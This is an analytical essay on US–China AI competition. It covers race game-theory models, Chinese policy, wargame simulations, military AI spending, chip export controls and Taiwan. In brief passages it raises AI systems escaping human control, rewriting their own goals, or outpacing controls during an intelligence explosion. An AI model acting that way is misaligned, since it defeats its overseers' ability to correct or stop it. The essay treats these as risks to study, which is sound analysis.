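Chinese officials have reason to worry about unemployment because it can cause unrest, even though voters can't remove a mayor over a data centre. Under the AI Plus plan, they are to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards fields that create work. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicized a case in which arbitrators had ruled against a company that dismissed a worker after giving his job to AI. Graylin cites World Bank figures that put about 40% of China's workforce in jobs exposed to AI, compared with more than 60% in the United States, though exposed workers don't necessarily lose their jobs.

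The Chinese government's security concerns only partly overlap with those of American AI researchers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for a system to manage AI risks. His examples were risks to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. An official could share all of these concerns without believing that an AI might escape human control.

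Some prominent scientists take loss of control seriously. Gao Wen, who sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy, wants restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but the government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

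### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Amodei's September essay on slowing down also called for the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. Asked about it on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

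Guo objected to the threats and the rivalry. In the answer reported by etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, he called for open and inclusive development but didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Beijing's general position is also flexible enough to justify either faster development or a safety agreement. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said the country was committed to "coordinating both development and security" and opposed technological blockades.

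Chinese experts were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong in December. "Development is paramount", Gao said, and regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The speakers are advisers and academics, so their remarks don't commit the government, though the Free Press Journal headlined its report *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. They did support safety cooperation with Washington, and Gong wanted compulsory reporting of AI incidents.

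US chip controls make an agreement with China harder. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society, asked what cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power. Amodei's proposal would keep China behind during the slowdown. Beijing would have more reason to consider a deal that limited both countries and eased the chip restrictions. But Washington would then have to give up part of its lead, and some Americans are willing to slow down only because of that lead.

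## Why rivals race when both would be safer going slower

The US and China could end up in an AI race even if neither wants one. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), arguing that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. An island country that builds a navy to protect its food imports could use the same ships to blockade a neighbour. The neighbour can't be sure what the ships are for, so it builds its own, and both countries end up poorer and no safer.

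Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and when nobody can tell a weapon for attack from a weapon for defence. Advanced AI may meet both conditions. The same model can find flaws in its owner's networks for engineers to repair, or in a rival's for spies to exploit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore disagree about who is ahead, and if each assumes the worst, both will speed up.

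Racing may also lead rivals to cut back on safety checks. If a system escapes human control, the accident could harm the loser of the race as much as the winner.

### How competition reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

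A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by cutting corners, but when it is small, a reckless team can beat a more capable one.

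Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly will win more often but take more risk in the races it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. When the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the extra risk cancels out what the runner-up would gain by winning, so the leader doesn't need to cut further. A leader with a margin of at least *e* can therefore be completely safe. If the two best teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

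Teams might also know their own capability *x* but nobody else's. Each then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, which means that weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. For a few sample values, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
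|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages show the direction of each effect, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity between governments in these units. Less enmity makes the race safer. More competitors usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

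The most surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Inspectors who told two governments that they were nearly level could therefore make the race more dangerous, unless they also convinced each government that the other was being careful. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

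### A worked example with two states

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose between careful and fast work. As in the model, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0. Careful work carries a 5% risk of disaster and fast work a 20% risk. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80% of the time.

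A fast state with a careful rival wins safely 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The rival wins safely 19% of the time (0.2 × 0.95). The fast state can therefore expect 0.64 + 0.19(1 − *e*), or 0.83 − 0.19*e*. The other combinations work the same way:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.95 − 0.475*e* |
| Fast | Careful | 17% | 0.83 − 0.19*e* |
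| Careful | Fast | 17% | 0.83 − 0.64*e* |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 0.80 − 0.40*e* |

If the rival is fast, being careful is better only when 0.83 − 0.64*e* is more than 0.80 − 0.40*e*, which is true when *e* is below 0.125. If the rival is careful, being careful is better when 0.95 − 0.475*e* is more than 0.83 − 0.19*e*, which is true when *e* is below about 0.42.

When enmity is below 0.125, each state does best by being careful, whatever the other does. Between 0.125 and 0.42, each does best by matching the other's choice. Both being careful and both racing are stable outcomes in this range, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Above 0.42, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

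Yet even then, both states would prefer mutual caution. At an enmity of 0.6, mutual caution is worth 0.665 to each state, while a mutual race is worth 0.56. Each wins half the time either way, so racing together only makes disaster four times as likely.

### What trust and agreements could change

In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to be careful. In the example, with an enmity of 0.2, caution is the better choice if the state puts that likelihood above 22%. The threshold rises to 55% with an enmity of 0.3 and to 92% with 0.4. Inspections that reassure two wary trading partners may therefore be far too weak for two states that think they might go to war.

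Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will be careful. So an agreement has to change what each side stands to gain. A promise to share the benefits of AI would make a rival's victory less harmful to the loser, and if both sides believed it, enmity might fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Catching cheats early could achieve even more. If a careful state noticed a rival speeding up and responded, so that the fast state won only 60% of the time, mutual caution would be stable up to an enmity of about 0.95.

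Governments might also come to fear disaster more. If a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0, both thresholds double, to 0.25 and about 0.84. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. In their model, two states each choose between a pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. If the states fear it enough, pausing is in each one's own interest.

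Their model also allows one state to be ahead. The leader may then be worried enough to pause while its rival treats the pause as a chance to overtake, which can't happen in the worked example. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. This argument is the weaker part of their paper, which has not been peer reviewed. Much of the evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to how leaders in Beijing judge the danger. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

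### Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate

In all these models, states have a reason to race only because the winner gains a lot over the loser. Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on an intelligence explosion. At the ordinary pace of progress, an American company with a six-month lead would have AI systems only slightly better than its rival's. But if AI did ten years' worth of research in one year, the same lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The rival could have its own explosion six months later, but in the meantime the leader could use its better systems to sabotage the rival's project.

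Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to advance very quickly, since other states could otherwise keep up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a losing country could still threaten to destroy American cities. AI might do this by finding submarines, as Aschenbrenner expects, or by locating mobile missile launchers or building a defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could frustrate these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

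A lead also might not last long enough, because Chinese developers are close behind and spies could steal the leader's weights. Distillation would help Chinese developers less during an intelligence explosion if the leader kept its best model secret, so theft would matter more.

Research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding suggests another obstacle. He argues that countries have risen to economic leadership more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than by inventing them first. In the late 19th century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States overtook other economies because it had the engineers to use better machine tools across its manufacturing. If AI follows this pattern, a country that adopts it widely could match one that builds the best models, and China is trying to do roughly this with its AI Plus plan. Supporters of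 the decisive-advantage view can answer that new technologies spread slowly because people have to learn to use them and reorganize their work, and that a superintelligence could do much of this itself.

That answer works better for software than for factories. A better drone can't be built without motors, batteries and assembly lines, and engineers have to test it in the air. China makes close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, well above the American share. Robots could eventually build more factories, but existing factories would have to make the first robots. All this takes time, and a lead of a few months may not be long enough.

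Cyberattacks are the main exception because they don't need new factories. A decisive advantage is most plausible if an intelligence explosion is very fast, the leader can keep its methods secret, and it can disable a rival's forces mainly through software. Since all three would have to hold, a lead of a few months would probably not be decisive. Nobody can be confident of this, though. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The same uncertainty is a problem for people who want to base national strategy on winning.

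### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who favour racing but argue that those premises count against it. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and governments understand this and want above all to survive, then a government that saw its rival about to win would have a strong motive to attack. Better secrecy could stop spies from stealing the technology and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

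The same premises make it more likely that the winner would lose control of its own system. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up or intervene. That pace would leave very little time to develop and test controls. If the controls failed, the winner would face a system that, by assumption, could defeat the armed forces of a great power. Even if they worked, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's institutions, as they could in a single national project.

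Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even poor inspections might provide enough assurance.

But that conclusion depends heavily on illustrative numbers. If a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, it would race however much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. Restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement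 brings the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

People who favour racing can also escape the trap by arguing that AI will bring a large but not decisive advantage. Falling behind would then still harm the United States, but an American lead wouldn't threaten China's survival, so China would have much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman don't object to this position, since they think the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects total dominance.

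### The case for racing

American politicians who favour speed usually argue that losing to China would be worse than the risks of going fast. Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. Defense Secretary Hegseth has written of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system may pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

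In the worked example's terms, these men think that enmity is high or that going fast adds little danger, and either belief can justify racing. If fast work carried a 6% risk of disaster instead of 20%, with careful work still at 5%, racing would be the best choice at any enmity above about 0.03. It would also be barely better for both sides to be careful than for both to race.

The disagreement is therefore largely about facts that nobody knows well. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The survey makes the danger hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much of it would go away if both countries slowed down.

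Some people might also prefer a disaster to defeat. That would be an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

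Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead is stronger, because he wants to use part of it for safety work. The model partly supports him, because a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But to get that far ahead, a country whose rival is close behind has to speed up just when the race is most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that it isn't clear how Washington would then get Beijing to accept its terms. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

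People who favour racing could reply that they don't need to trust Washington completely, only more than they trust Beijing. The comparison is reasonable if one of the two is bound to build superintelligence soon, but it is much less relevant to whether an agreement could stop both.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is no such race yet, at least on China's side. He says the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The danger is that Beijing will believe Washington is racing and start racing too.

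The story gives the companies that tell it an argument against regulation. An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors reports that Silicon Valley's largest firms promote the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues say this resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

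A company's interest in the story doesn't make it false. China's behavior matters more, and its government still seems mainly interested in spreading AI through the economy. That supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China, but it fits poorly with the idea that talk creates the race. American talk of a race to AGI was already prominent by the end of 2024, when a congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project, yet the plan Beijing published in August 2025 was about adoption. Either talk takes a long time to have an effect, or Beijing pays more attention to actions such as chip controls.

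American developers would have reasons to race even if China had no AI industry, because they compete closely with each other and none can slow down alone without falling behind. Competition with China isn't their main reason for hurrying.

Talk can still matter when two governments are close to switching between caution and racing. In the worked example with an enmity of 0.3, a government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful should be careful too. If speeches and advertisements reduce its estimate to 50%, it should race. Its rival will see it speed up and have more reason to do the same.

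### What players do in simulated races

Nobody has seen two governments race to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to role-play such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, who formed two teams for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

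In each turn, a team took up to two political actions of its own invention and divided its research effort among different AI technologies. The teams moved at the same time and could keep some moves secret, and a facilitator decided the results. The research eventually led to AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and a dice roll helped determine whether a team's finished system was safe.

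Several outcomes came up repeatedly:

- More than one team often finished its AI on the last turn, so there was no single winner.
- Companies told governments that safety was important and then neglected it in their own research.
- In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader, often with a cyberattack.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the AI jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it.
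- No team delayed the release of a finished system because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

Players sometimes paused research before anyone reached the most advanced AI, and those games often ended without catastrophe. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between the rivals. After running many sessions, the facilitators had become much more worried that a race could lead to war. They had also come to accept the idea of China winning, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

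These results resemble the models' predictions, but the game's rules produced some of the results. A facilitator could announce a scientific breakthrough to everyone, which made it easier for several teams to finish together. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to cheat, which encourages cheating. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, which left the players less time to negotiate.

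The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and summarized the lessons with a fourth researcher. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, so the "China" in the game was usually a Westerner's idea of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these problems and would like other teams to run similar games in other parts of the world.

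The players' refusal to delay a finished system is harder to dismiss, because many of them worked in AI governance or were training to, and one might expect them to be more cautious than real executives. But decisions in a game cause no real harm, and players on the last turn also want to see how the story ends.

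## How competition in AI becomes military competition

The fourth step of the chain comes true only if Washington and Beijing build up their military forces because of each other and AI is part of the build-up. Commercial competition between American and Chinese AI companies isn't enough.

### Whether the contest is an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a strict test for an arms race. Two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and must do so because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Military spending historically grew by 4–5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in Wallace's arms races.

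Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He wrote that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and interdependence, but that their spending is far too small for an arms race. One estimate put AI research at $5 billion, or about 0.7%, of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%. He called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whoever learns to use AI best.

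The latest American budget request looks more like an arms race. President Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for the military in fiscal year 2027, 42% more than the year before (Edwards 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from about $225 million to about $55 billion, or 3.7% of the whole request, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*. Much of that money would buy and maintain drones or train people to use them, so AI's share is smaller, but Scharre's 1% may soon be out of date.

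The requested increases need approval from Congress. In August lawmakers supported some of them but disputed how the Pentagon would use the money, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the part of the budget that the bill covers, which excludes nuclear weapons programmes and military construction. The committee called this the largest such sum in American history after adjusting for inflation, but noted that it was 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

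China's announced military budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2022. Outside estimates of its spending are much higher, but Wallace's test uses the growth rate, not the size of the budget. So even if Congress granted Trump's whole request, only the United States would clearly be above the threshold.

The American increase also has mixed causes. Fox News attributes the drone money mainly to Ukraine and the Middle East, where Iran's cheap drones forced the United States and its allies to fire expensive interceptors. But the new group replaces Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023 expressly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and the Senate committee names China first among America's adversaries. The two states are therefore arming partly because of each other, which is an arms race in the ordinary sense but doesn't meet Wallace's definition.

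Scharre's percentage alone can't show whether this is an arms race, because AI could be a small part of the spending in a real one. AI is also cheap for armed forces, since private companies pay for most of the research. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* cites this private funding to reject the term "arms race", arguing that the leading companies seek profit and don't build weapons. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead compares the contest to the nuclear arms race. CEPA is right about the companies' motives, but spies can use commercial models too, so private spending can add to military power without appearing in any defence budget.

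Governments can also start arming because they have misjudged a rival. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misjudge China's abilities when they think it would win if the United States slowed down. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 already assumes a race. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) reports that the phrase "in the AI arms race" appears in a passage about system architecture.

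Scharre considers the situation a security dilemma and thinks it is dangerous even without runaway spending. He worries most that militaries in a hurry will skip tests. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem because of schedule pressure. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

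### General models in planning, intelligence and hacking

Commercial AI becomes military power most quickly when soldiers and spies are given the same models that companies sell. In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each to adapt their models for military work. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, the NSA has continued its work with Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. That work reportedly covers American military networks as well as those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament".

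China's armed forces are adapting commercial models too. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's models to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The figures are the researchers' own and don't show how good the assessments were.

Beijing doesn't publish what such programmes cost. The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which concluded from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts, so the true figure is probably much higher now.

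The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI models has almost no military value because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This argument is more convincing for planning and logistics than for hacking. A spy agency can start using a better model within days, and one serious flaw that the other side hasn't found may be enough to get into a network.

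### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, but jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so both armies have a reason to let the drone finish the attack on its own.

Replicator was meant to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $1 billion, but it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The administration wants $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 50 times Replicator's budget. Such a large request shows a change in priorities, but Replicator's record suggests that money alone won't quickly produce working swarms.

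China's best-documented project is the Jiutian, a 16-tonne drone that the state aircraft maker AVIC exhibited in November 2024 and first flew in December 2025. Chinese state media say it can carry about six tonnes and release swarms of smaller drones in flight. Its cost and the number on order are not public, and outsiders have not seen it launch a swarm in combat conditions.

Scharre fears what he calls an arms race in speed. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side may have to take people out of its decisions to keep up, even if the machines make worse choices. He expects this to take decades in physical warfare, but it could happen sooner in cyberspace, where there are no vehicles to build or move. In November Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but the pressure Scharre describes would remain.

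### Faster weapons research and production

AI can also help a country design and build ordinary weapons faster. In December 2025 the US Navy announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, software from Palantir that uses AI to plan work in shipyards. According to the navy, a trial at one submarine builder cut a scheduling job from 160 hours to under 10 minutes.

Chinese naval engineers have reported similar savings. In early 2023, a team at the China Ship Design and Research Center published a study in which AI laid out a warship's electrical system in about a day, a job they said would take human designers most of a year. The centre hasn't published the cost, and nobody outside it has verified the result.

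Even if AI produces schedules and wiring plans faster, a country still needs shipyards to build the ships. US naval intelligence has estimated China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times that of the United States, so if both countries get equally good design software, China can turn more of the designs into ships. AI would help the United States most if it made discoveries that don't depend on large factories, such as the submarine detection Aschenbrenner expects, but no public programme in either country has come close to that.

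### How chip controls work

The United States restricts the chips that all Chinese military uses of AI need, rather than trying to stop each use separately. Under the controls, which began in October 2022, a seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department to export chips above a certain performance. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

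The controls also cover many chips made abroad. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American software or machines, and American law treats a chip made with them as if it came from the United States. The US government can therefore forbid a Taiwanese factory from making certain chips for a Chinese customer.

The official purpose of US export controls on China has been partly military from the start. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the controls as a way to stop China from modernizing its forces. In December 2024 the bureau added rules on memory chips and chip-making equipment. These went further and were meant to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It is hard for Beijing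 to tell whether such a policy is aimed at China's army or its industry.

In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sales to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Officials still normally refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. JPMorganChase attributes the wider change in policy partly to China's hold over critical minerals, which makes Washington reluctant to provoke Beijing, and partly to chip and AI companies' argument that they need foreign revenue to stay ahead.

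Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them, which is consistent with Beijing's own limits on imports.

### The November rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

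The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. Any data centre in the world now needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP from American-controlled chips to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad come under the rule if their owner starts serving such customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

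The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives 19 November as the date of issue, but the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November ("super intelligence" here means AI of any kind). The text became available for public inspection on 16 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

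The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system, so a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places. That would be enough to run many models but not to train a frontier model, for which companies link tens of thousands of chips. Officials have also tried to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones by exempting the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

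The remote-access rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from the Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud computing, and that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access. The bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already banned much of this business. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

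### Whether the controls slow China

The clearest evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies have also rented many chips abroad, which they probably wouldn't have done if domestic chips were as good. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he has reason to say so because he is an official defending the policy.

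Critics argue that the controls force China to build its own chip industry, which will make the controls useless. Chinese buyers used to prefer Nvidia, but some now have no better choice than Huawei. JPMorganChase notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China can't buy abroad. The prototype had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

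But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about $20 billion, and a third round in 2024 raised about $47 billion. The controls probably sped up that effort, but nobody can measure by how much.

Both sides can be right, because the controls reduce China's computing power now but may strengthen its chip industry in the 2030s. If the most important advances in AI come before 2030, as Aschenbrenner expects, the controls help Washington more than they hurt it. They look much worse if progress takes decades, or if adoption matters more than having the best model.

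### Why Taiwan's factories matter

The AI contest also depends on Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China claims Taiwan as its territory and hasn't ruled out force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty that obliges it to fight. In 2023 the director of the CIA said that Xi had told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though that doesn't mean Xi had decided to invade.

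Taiwan's chips may make war more likely for two main reasons. First, export controls have cut Chinese AI companies off from TSMC's most advanced chips, so China would lose less than the United States if TSMC's factories stopped, and it could use a blockade to halt American AI. Second, Beijing might decide to act early if it feared an unbeatable American lead in AI.

Others believe the factories protect Taiwan, an idea known as the "silicon shield". An invader couldn't run them without foreign machines, materials and software, as well as thousands of engineers. Chinese manufacturers still buy huge numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips for cars and electronics. The factories also give the United States more reason to defend the island, and Beijing knows this. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual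 output.

China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so chips alone are unlikely to determine whether it attacks. They could affect the timing, though, and their deterrent effect seems to be weakening. Each advance in Chinese chip-making reduces what Beijing would lose in a war, and the export controls encourage those advances. TSMC has also promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it already makes some advanced chips. That will eventually make American AI less vulnerable to a blockade, but it will also give Washington one less reason to defend the island. For the next few years, the United States will still depend on Taiwan for its best AI chips, and China will depend on it for many of its ordinary ones.

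## Whether the race could lead to sabotage or war

The AI race could also start a conflict unrelated to Taiwan if a government that was falling behind attacked its rival's AI projects while it still could. In quite a few of the *Intelligence Rising* games, the losing side did this, often with a cyberattack.

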